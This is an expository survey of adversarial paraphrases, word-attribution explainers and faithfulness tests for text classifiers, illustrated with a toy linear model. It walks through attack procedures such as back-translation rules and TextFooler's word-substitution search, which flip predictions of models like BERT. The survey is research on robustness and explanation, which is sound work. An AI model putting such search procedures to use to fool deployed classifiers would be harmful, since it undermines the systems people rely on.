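# Adversarial paraphrases as tests of explanations for text classifiers: when a changed prediction counts as evidence

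## Text classifiers, word-importance explanations and adversarial paraphrases

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and are hard for people to interpret. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain individual predictions, most often by scoring how much each word mattered. They have also found that many classifiers are brittle, meaning that replacing one word with a synonym can change the predicted class even though the meaning of the text stays the same.

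A word-importance explanation may be wrong about the classifier, and there is no ground truth to check it against. When a harmless rewording changes the predicted class, that change is a fact about the classifier, so it might serve as a check on the explanation. Whether it can depends on what exactly we can infer from the change.

### What a classifier outputs

A text classifier computes a score for each class, which can be any number. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with invented outputs for real sentences from film reviews. The imaginary model gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive, which is the correct class. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling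 suspense drama" only a 0.18 probability of being negative, so it wrongly predicts "positive".

A flip is a change in the predicted class after a change to the input. It can reflect a small or large change in the model's probabilities. In a two-class problem, a fall in the probability of the originally predicted class from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 is not.

A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It knows five words, each with a fixed weight:

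| Word | slow | but | charming | movie | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −9 | 0 | +11 | −1 | −3 |

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, regardless of their order or context. It predicts "positive" if the sum *s* is above zero and "negative" otherwise, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

"Slow but charming movie" scores −9 + 0 + 11 − 1 = +1, so the classifier predicts "positive" with probability 0.73. Replacing "movie" with "film" lowers the score by 2, to −1, so the prediction becomes "negative", also with probability 0.73. The prediction changed even though the sentence still contains "charming", which has by far the largest positive weight, and "slow", which has the largest negative one. Those two weights nearly cancel, which left the original score only 1 above zero, so a drop of 2 was enough to make it negative.

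Real classifiers do learn associations like the one that counts "film" against a review, though that example may look contrived. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

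### Adversarial examples and paraphrases

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, give a formal definition of an adversarial example. Let *f* be a classifier that maps texts to classes, and let *x* be a text. Another text *x′* is an adversarial example for *x* if

S(x, x′) ≥ θ and f(x) ≠ f(x′),

where *S* is some measure of similarity between texts and θ is a threshold fixed in advance. In words: the two texts are similar enough, and the classifier puts them in different classes. In practice a program finds *x′* by trying many rewordings.

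Which texts count as adversarial examples depends on the choice of *S*. If *S* counts shared letters, then "slow but charmless movie" is very close to "slow but charming movie", even though a classifier should label them differently. Madsen and colleagues go beyond the formula by requiring that the correct label stay the same while the predicted label changes, which in many applications amounts to requiring a paraphrase. An adversarial paraphrase is an adversarial example that also keeps the meaning of the original text. Changing "movie" to "film" qualifies on any ordinary reading. The definition doesn't specify which of the two predictions is correct, so the classifier may have been wrong about the original text and right about the paraphrase.

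### Six ways to score words

An attribution is an explanation that scores each word's importance to the prediction, and an explainer is a method that produces explanations. Six explainers recur in the literature on flips.

**Gradient.** A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change slightly. Because each word has many numbers, software has to combine their gradients into one score, usually by taking their overall size (a norm). As Madsen and colleagues point out, this discards the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look alike. In the toy classifier, if each position in the sentence is represented by five on/off values, one per vocabulary word, the gradient at every position is the same list of five weights, so all four words get the same score of about 14.6.

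**Gradient × input** multiplies each number in a word's representation by its gradient and adds up the products. The result is what the word would contribute if the network were a linear function. For the toy sentence, it returns the four weights −9, 0, +11 and −1.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient describes the model only near the input, and it can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* alone raised the output. Their method starts from an empty baseline (for text, typically representations made of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. The scores then add up to the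 difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It hides random selections of words, records the classifier's probability for each altered text, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the texts closest to the original. Each word's coefficient in this model is its importance score. Because the method caps the number of words in the explanation, some words may get no score.

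**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Write v(S) for the output when only the words in a set *S* are present. The score of word *i* in a text of *n* words is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other words. This is the average change in output when word *i* joins the words already there, over every order in which the words could arrive. Four words make 16 subsets and thirty make more than a billion, so in practice programs work from a sample.

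**Leave-one-out**, also known as occlusion, is the simplest of the six. It removes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the output falls. The scores depend on which output is measured. For the toy classifier's sum, they equal the weights. For the probability of "positive", they are +0.73 for "charming", −0.27 for "slow", −0.15 for "movie" and 0 for "but". The score for "slow" shrinks to about a third the size of the score for "charming" because removing "slow" can only raise the probability from 0.73 to at most 1.

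Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out all give signed scores, which are positive for words that support the class and negative for words that count against it. The plain gradient has a sign in principle but often loses it, and the other scores lose theirs if the software reports only magnitudes. The sign matters when someone tests an explanation by changing the text. Deleting "movie" from the toy sentence raises the classifier's probability that the review is positive from 0.73 to 0.88. A reader could predict this increase from a score of −1 for "movie", but not from an unsigned score of 1.

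So many methods return the same four weights because the toy model is linear, meaning that each input adds its own fixed amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that gradient × input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out coincide for linear models. They also found that a very shallow network trained on film reviews comes close to this case. For other models, one number per word is not enough. If "not" reverses the effect of "good", for example, no pair of scores can correctly predict the effects of deleting "not", deleting "good" and deleting both.

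Explainers also differ in how they define the absence of a word. For a linear model and independent words, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is the weight times the difference between the word's value in this text and its average value. Suppose "film" has a weight of −3 and occurs in one review out of five. In a review without the word, "film" then scores −3 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.6. If absence instead means deleting words from the sentence, "film" gets no score and the SHAP scores are again the four weights. Both definitions are legitimate, and in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the disagreement between explainers to choices like this one. The disagreement is large. Krishna and colleagues, whom they cite, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

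An input's contribution to an output can differ from the effect of changing that input. Ancona and colleagues imagine a forecast of capital equal to 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The first investment accounts for most of the forecast ($105,000 against $10,000), but the next dollar would add far more if put into the second. Most word scores measure what the words now present contribute. Searching for a flip is closer to deciding where to put the next dollar, since it means looking for the change that would move the output.

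### Faithfulness and plausibility

Because so many explainers produce different results, we need a standard for judging them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

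Faithfulness and plausibility can each exist without the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes the extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. A list of the words that people said had guided their own judgement, presented as the model's reasons, would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

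An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the real basis of the prediction. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. With the toy classifier, for example, most readers would probably prefer an explanation that gave "movie" a score of zero, since the word expresses no opinion, but that explanation would be wrong. If an explainer reports an odd-looking score, such as −3 for "film", either the classifier has a quirk or the explainer has made an error, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

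Researchers agree much more on what faithfulness means than on how to measure it. Lyu and colleagues find no agreed formal definition, and researchers tend to define it by whatever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to a few assumptions, two of which matter for changed predictions. The first is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deleting the top-scoring words and watching the prediction. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Both are open to doubt, and the independence assumption fails whenever words interact. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is of little use, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful an explainer is, for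 which models and on which inputs.

### Three questions for a flip

People use flips to answer three different questions, and the same flip can be good evidence on one and poor evidence on another.

The wording of the toy sentence affects the model's prediction. Running both versions shows this without an explainer, because the model assigns them different classes.

In the toy case, the flipped prediction can mislead someone checking whether an explanation names the right words. The true weights rank "charming" first, "slow" second and "movie" third, but changing "movie" flipped the prediction. Someone who expected the flip to identify the most important word would mark down an attribution that gives this ranking, even though it is correct by construction.

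Manna and Sett argue that a faithful explanation should change when the decision does, since different outputs from similar texts must come from different reasoning. In the toy case, the true attribution goes from −9, 0, +11, −1 to −9, 0, +11, −3. This reverses the decision, but only one of the four scores changes, and the words in each position keep the same rank.

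## Paraphrases that change a prediction, offered as explanations

The most direct way to use a paraphrase that changes a prediction is to show the user both texts and their predictions, without an explainer. This requires a program that finds such pairs and some assurance that the two texts mean the same thing.

### Paraphrases by way of translation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, generate paraphrases by machine-translating a sentence *x* into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation models give every possible English sentence *x′* a probability P(x′|x) of being the result. This probability is higher for sentences that keep the content of *x*, and also for sentences that sound natural, because translation models learn what ordinary English looks like.

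The raw probability is not comparable from one sentence to the next. A sentence with twenty good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, while a sentence with one good paraphrase gives it a large share. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

If a sentence returns unchanged with probability 0.04 and a paraphrase also has probability 0.04, the paraphrase gets the top score of 1. To set the minimum score, the researchers asked crowd workers whether pairs of sentences were equivalent and chose the cut-off that best separated the accepted pairs from the rejected ones. The cut-off was 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

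The program then runs the paraphrases through the model until the prediction changes or the scores fall below the cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues call a paraphrase that changes the prediction a semantically equivalent adversary. One model that answers questions about pictures gave the answer "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to "What colour is the tray?"

People were no better at this than the program. For each of 100 correctly classified review sentences, three crowd workers each had ten attempts at a rewording that would flip the prediction, with immediate feedback. Other workers, at least ten per pair, then rated whether the rewording kept the meaning. The workers succeeded in 25% of the 300 trials and the program in 26%. When workers instead picked the best of the program's top five candidates, the success rate rose to 33%. The workers' rewordings changed 43 characters on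 average and the program's changed nine, so the program's pairs show more precisely which wording mattered.

### From single flips to replacement rules

A list of flipped sentences is tedious to read, and a user may not see what they have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turn each flip into candidate search-and-replace rules. From "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" the program extracts the smallest change, "What → Which", and versions that add a neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN". It then discards rules that too often damage the meaning, such as "What → Which", which turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

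From the rules that remain, the program picks a small set *R* that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · flip(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is the text after the replacement and "flip" is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it does not. Each text counts once, through the best rule that flips it, so a rule that flips only texts already covered adds little. Finding the best set exactly is infeasible for large problems. The program instead adds whichever rule brings the largest gain, again and again, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total.

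For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested fastText, a small classifier of that period that averages vectors for single words and word pairs. It is much closer to the toy classifier than to a current language model, and nobody should carry its percentages over to newer systems. They trained it on one collection of film reviews and tested it on sentences from another. These are some of the rules they found, with the share of all correct predictions that each one flipped:

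| Replacement | Flipped | Example before replacement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie → film | 2% | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" | negative → positive |
| film → movie | 1% | "Excellent film" | positive → negative |
| is → was | 4% | "Ray Charles is legendary" | positive → negative |
| this → that | 1% | "Now this is a movie I really dislike" | negative → positive |

The first two rules are consistent with each other. In the printed examples, "film" pushes this classifier towards "positive" and "movie" towards "negative", the reverse of the toy classifier. A single flipped review could not have shown whether the effect was specific to that sentence. The rule "is → was" preserves meaning less exactly because it changes the tense, but it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so the correct label stays the same.

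In a second study, 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten such rules each, trying to flip as many correct predictions as possible without changing the meaning. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those they thought preserved meaning; only the first ten they accepted counted. The program's accepted rules flipped 10.9% of correct sentiment predictions, compared with 3.3% for the participants' own. Participants took an average of 12.9 minutes to write rules and 5.4 minutes to check the program's. On questions about pictures, the program's accepted rules flipped 14.2% of correct predictions and the participants' own flipped 3.0%.

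The same study exposed a weakness in the semantic score. The program was supposed to pass only rules that keep the meaning at least 90% of the time, but the experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 sentiment rules and only 8.7 of the 20 rules for picture questions. Without human checking, more than half of the rules for picture questions would have been bad evidence.

The rules that survive describe real behavior in the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 16 widely accepted sentiment rules to the training data and retrained the model on the enlarged set. In a test set built from correct predictions, the rules caused errors on 12.6% of texts before retraining and 3.4% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same. They present this as a debugging method to be used alongside explanations. But a rule also partly serves as an explanation, since a user can learn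 from it how the classifier treats a word across many texts.

### Searching one word at a time

Back-translation is inaccurate for long texts, and many later researchers have preferred to swap individual words. A widely used program of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed to work without access to the classifier's internals. It proceeds as follows:

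1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the deletion itself flips the prediction, add the rise in the probability of the new class. Sort the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, and keep those with the same part of speech.
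3. Put each candidate into the sentence and discard it if a sentence encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, rates the result as too far from the original.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the prediction, take the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the predicted class's probability most, and go on to the next word.

On the toy sentence, this ranking follows the leave-one-out scores, with "charming" first, then "movie", then "slow". It excludes "but" because it is a function word. The toy vocabulary contains no synonym for "charming", so the program moves on to "movie", replaces it with "film", and stops because the prediction changes.

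Suppose the classifier's vocabulary had a sixth word, "delightful", with a weight of +9. "Slow but delightful movie" scores −1, so the search would stop at the first word it tried, and the user would not be shown "film". Which flip the user sees therefore depends on the order of the search and on which synonyms are available. Deleting "movie" raises the probability of "positive", while replacing it with "film" lowers it, so deletion and substitution can give opposite results for the same word.

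Over many texts, ranking words by deletion is still a good guide to where a classifier is sensitive. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to classification by further training. Replacing about 17% of the words in short film reviews lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Replacing the same share of words at random lowered it only to 68.3%.

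### Whether the pairs are paraphrases

These figures count as evidence about paraphrases only if the new words keep the original meaning. Jin and colleagues thought they mostly did. Human judges compared 100 film-review sentences with their altered versions, scoring each pair 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar, and the average was 0.91. People also gave the original and altered sentences the same sentiment label 92% of the time. Yet one pair presented as a typical success changes "impossibly contrived situations" to "impossibly engineered circumstances", and "engineered" is a much weaker criticism than "contrived" in a film review.

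Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that asking judges whether two texts were "similar" was the problem, since long texts that differ in a few words are similar even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's pairs averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, which uses a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. Both are below 4, the score for "agree". A grammar checker found more errors after the change than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the older attack's. In one case "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched from "positive" to "negative", which looks like a reasonable reading of the new sentence.

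Different settings may explain part of the gap between the two studies. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5. Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find stricter limits, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the share of texts on which the attack succeeded fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On Yelp reviews, success fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. The word limit accounted for most of the drop in success. Some attacks still succeeded, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which changed BERT's prediction.

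Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed crowd workers single substitutions from four attacks, with the surrounding words, and counted a substitution as valid if its average rating for preserving meaning was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's substitutions passed. An attack usually replaces several words, and the researchers required every replacement to be valid. At a 24% pass rate, the chance that all are valid falls to about 6% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, and about 1% for the weakest attack.

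That calculation treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues believe this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers become less willing to accept a text as its changes pile up. But the estimate could also be too low if good substitutions cluster in certain texts, such as those full of words with plain synonyms. Hauser and colleagues also point out that the strict limits used by Morris and colleagues exclude substitutions that people accept. The exact share of valid pairs remains uncertain, but the studies all indicate that most of the flips from the original attacks are not evidence about paraphrases.

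Results are better in a more recent study from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Each question had about five rewordings. At least one rewording flipped the answer on 114 questions, or 13%. Some rewordings should flip the answer, because "Is X present?" and "Can you rule out X?" call for opposite answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the rewordings that changed the clinical operation in this way, then those that inverted the question's polarity, which left 104 flipped questions. The other 10 had flipped only on rewordings that were not paraphrases.

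The count is for one specially trained model, and fixed rules sorted the rewordings. Clinicians had individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions, so subtler changes of meaning could remain. The contrast with TextFooler still makes sense, because the medical rewordings came from a ready-made collection, whereas TextFooler keeps changing words until the prediction changes. The easiest way to change a sentiment classifier's prediction is to change the sentiment, so a search for changed predictions tends to select the pairs whose meaning has shifted.

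### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, a bank tells a customer that its model rejected their loan application at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The same calculation, a search for the nearest input that the model classifies differently, can also produce an adversarial example. Yet people accept the statement about income as an explanation and treat the adversarial example as a sign that the model is broken.

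Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changed quantities mean to people. A change in income means something to a loan applicant, unlike a change in the redness of one pixel. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. Text is an awkward case for Browne and Swift's account, because readers understand both "movie" and "film" but still can't see why replacing one with the other changes the prediction.

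Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, rejects the equivalence with a thought experiment. Imagine a classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer. It still has counterfactuals, because some picture of a 9 is the nearest one to a given picture of a 3 that gets a different label. But nobody can fool it, so it has no adversarial examples. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. In his definitions, a counterfactual to *x* is an input *c* for which

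d(x, c) is minimal subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where *d* is a measure of distance. An adversarial example is any input *a* with d(x, a) < ε, f(a) ≠ f(x) and f(a) different from the true label of *a*. This is stricter than the definition from Manna and Sett, which asks only for similarity and a flip.

The two definitions also differ on distance: an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input, while a counterfactual has to be the closest. Freiesleben argues that this matters because any needless change will look like a cause. If the counterfactual shown to a loan applicant also switches the applicant's gender, the applicant will conclude that gender mattered, even if the model ignores it. A paraphrase that replaces four words when replacing one would have changed the prediction misleads its reader in the same way.

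Whether a flip counts as adversarial therefore depends on the right label, which usually comes from human judgement. Someone who thinks "slow but charming" is favourable will say the toy classifier got the "film" version wrong, which makes the pair adversarial. Someone who thinks it is unfavourable will say the classifier got the "movie" version wrong and the new noun happened to correct it. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label because even experts disagree, and lukewarm reviews may well be among them.

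If a paraphrase preserves a text's meaning and the correct label depends only on meaning, a changed prediction shows that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Some labels depend on more than meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

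Counterfactual methods for text usually don't require edits to preserve meaning. They can change "charming" to "dull", and a good classifier should then change its prediction. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (El Zini and Awad, 2022) compared two such methods, MiCE and Polyjuice, on sentiment data and found no obvious connection between the generated texts and the originals for either method. Such edits can show a user what would have led to a different outcome, but a changed prediction is evidence of an error only if someone has judged what the new label should be.

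### Many flips around one decision

A single flip locates one place on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses many flips to trace that boundary. LIME fits a small linear model to random variations of the input, and if the input is far from the boundary, nearly all of those variations can fall on the same side.

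ABLE starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, an attack looks for a small change that flips the prediction, and a second attack starts from the flipped point and looks for a small change that flips it back. This gives two nearby points on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, to separate the points on one side from those on the other, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. The weights of a linear classifier fix the direction of its boundary, so a good fit to the toy classifier would rank "charming" above "movie", which the single flip could not do.

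Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE with three types of neural network on six sets of tabular data, such as census and credit records. They measured fidelity by R², which equals 1 when the small model reproduces the network's probabilities exactly. The best version of ABLE averaged 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME and 0.61 for the strongest rival. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because they tested each rival on points drawn by its own sampling procedure, so LIME may have had to fit a wider and more varied region. ABLE's advantage in stability was much smaller. To measure it, the researchers added slight noise to an input and compared the five most important features before and after. The four versions of ABLE averaged between 0.90 and 0.93 on an overlap score with a maximum of 1, and a refined version of LIME reached 0.90.

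Khadka and colleagues leave text to future work. Moving from tables to text is a large step because a program can raise an income slightly but cannot make a similarly small change to a word like "movie". The program could slightly change the numbers that represent the word inside the network, but most of the resulting points would not correspond to any sentence.

### Language models that search for the flip

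For text, researchers increasingly ask a language model to write the altered version. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduce a method called iFlip, in which a language model edits a text to move a separate classifier, here BERT, to a chosen target class. If the classifier does not switch, the language model gets feedback and tries again, and the loop stops at the first success. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from an explainer such as SHAP or LIME, or the language model's own written criticism of its attempt. (Language models that write counterfactuals about their own decisions raise further problems.)

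Using OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three language models tested, iFlip with written criticism flipped the classifier's label on 98% of film reviews, compared with 59% to 89% for three earlier methods. On news items, which the classifier sorts into four topics, it flipped 74%, compared with 31% to 51% for the earlier methods. Wang and colleagues call a counterfactual valid when the classifier's label changes to the target. They do not require the edit to preserve meaning, and an edit that moves a news item from sports to business is unlikely to do so. The similarity between original and edited texts was around 0.5 for news items and 0.8 to 0.9 for film reviews, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

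As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure but gave the language model no feedback, randomly chosen words, or the words that the explainer had ranked least important. On film reviews, the success rate was 96.4% with no feedback, 97.0% with random words, 97.0% with SHAP's lowest-ranked words and 96.8% with its highest-ranked words. Across explainers and datasets, using the top-ranked words instead of the bottom-ranked ones raised the flip rate by about 1% and reduced the amount of editing by 11%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language models often rephrase whole sentences without using the list. If so, a successful flip is poor evidence that the listed words drove the original decision, although the smaller edits are modest evidence in the explainers' favour.

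Three people also rated counterfactuals for ten news items on a six-point scale. For how completely the counterfactual explained the classifier's decision, iFlip averaged 5.1, and two earlier methods averaged 3.3 and 2.8. The sample was small, and the raters could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the explanation was convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful.

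### What one valid flip establishes

Suppose checks confirm that two texts mean the same thing, differ in one word, and get different labels from the classifier. The user then knows that changing that word was enough to change this decision while the rest of the text stayed fixed.

A flip is often also a sign that the original decision was close. In the X-ray study, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared questions whose answers flipped after paraphrasing with questions whose answers did not. Given one of each, the model was more uncertain about the original wording of the question that flipped roughly 82% of the time. A flip may therefore be due as much to a close decision as to the importance of the changed word.

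Such a paraphrase does not tell the user why the classifier made the original decision. Take a second toy classifier that gives "movie" a weight of +1, "film" a weight of −1 and every other word zero. It calls "slow but charming movie" positive with probability 0.73 and "slow but charming film" negative with probability 0.73, as the first classifier does. The first reached "positive" because "charming" outweighed "slow", while the second gives both words zero weight. The movie–film pair cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Deleting "charming" from "slow but charming movie" does, because the probability of "positive" drops almost to zero in the first classifier and stays at 0.73 in the second.

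## Tests that delete the words an explanation names

Deleting "charming" distinguished the two toy classifiers, but swapping "movie" for "film" could not. In most tests of faithfulness, a researcher likewise deletes or masks the words that an explanation names, runs the classifier again and measures how far the prediction moves. These erasure tests need no human judgement of the explanation, and a program can run them on thousands of texts. But a text with its key words missing may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, in which case the new prediction may reveal little about the original decision.

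### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that many later papers use. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone),

where both probabilities on the right are for the class predicted on the full text. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction depended on the named words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the named words are enough to support the prediction by themselves.

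The toy classifier gives "slow but charming movie" a 0.73 probability of being positive. Suppose an explanation names only "charming". Without that word, the sum is −10 and the probability is almost zero, so comprehensiveness is about 0.73. "Charming" alone has a sum of 11 and a probability of almost 1, so sufficiency is about −0.27. Sufficiency is negative because the classifier gives "charming" alone a higher positive probability than the whole sentence, since "slow" no longer lowers the sum. An explanation that named only "movie" would score badly, with a comprehensiveness of −0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.46.

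Now suppose the explanation names both "charming" and "slow", which have by far the largest weights. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.46 and sufficiency rises to −0.15, so both scores get worse even though the explanation is more complete. This happens because both scores measure support for the predicted class, and "slow" counts against it.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the scores to seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, LIME's rankings averaged 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random rankings. The scores can therefore distinguish an explainer's rankings from random ones, but the researchers offered them as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

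### Scoring a whole ranking

An attribution gives every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words it "names". DeYoung and colleagues avoided a single cut-off by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results. A common variant deletes the words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the falls in probability:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(x) − p(x without its top i words)],

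where *i* runs from 1 to *N*, the number of words. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The curve plots the probability against the number of words deleted, and a ranking that puts the important words first makes it drop early, which leaves a large area above it.

For the toy sentence, the true weights give the deletion order "charming", "but", "movie", "slow". After each of the first three deletions, the probability is 0.73 lower than for the full sentence. After the fourth, the text is empty, so the sum is zero and the probability is 0.5, which is 0.23 lower. The score is the average of these four falls, 0.61. The reverse order scores −0.14. All other orders of these four words score between these two values, inclusive, so even a perfect explanation cannot score close to 1.

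Another test compares an attribution with the leave-one-out scores for the same text. On the toy sentence, the true weights and the leave-one-out scores put the words in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Their ordinary correlation is only 0.95, even though the weights are correct, because probabilities flatten out near 1. In 2019, Jain and Wallace used this kind of test on attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much it draws on each word. They found little correlation and concluded that attention was not a faithful explanation. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues objected that a low correlation shows only that two explanations differ, since nobody has established that leave-one-out is faithful. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this limitation.

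### Deleting words until the prediction flips

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines two further tests, which are based on whether the prediction flips instead of how far its probability falls. The first gives an explanation a 1 if deleting its top-ranked word flips the prediction and a 0 otherwise. The second deletes words in order of importance and records the fraction removed when the prediction first flips, or 1 if it never does. A lower fraction is better.

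On the toy sentence, deleting "charming" flips the prediction, so the true attribution scores 1 on the first test and 1/4 on the second. An explanation that ranked "movie" first would score 0 on the first test. Replacing "movie" with "film" also flips the prediction, but a deletion test cannot detect that kind of dependence on wording.

Flip measures are also coarse when a decision is close. The toy classifier labels "slow but charming film" negative with a sum of −1, and deleting either "slow" or "film" flips the prediction. An explanation that ranks "film" first therefore scores the same as one that ranks "slow" first, even though "slow" has three times the weight. The two explanations do differ in comprehensiveness, which is 0.73 for "slow" and 0.61 for "film".

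When the classifier is confident or the text is long, the prediction may flip only after many deletions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports that many models changed their decision only after a large fraction of the input was removed, particularly models that spread their attention over hundreds of words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that on medical records, a modified attention mechanism reduced the average number of words deleted before a flip from 220 to 44, which is still a long explanation.

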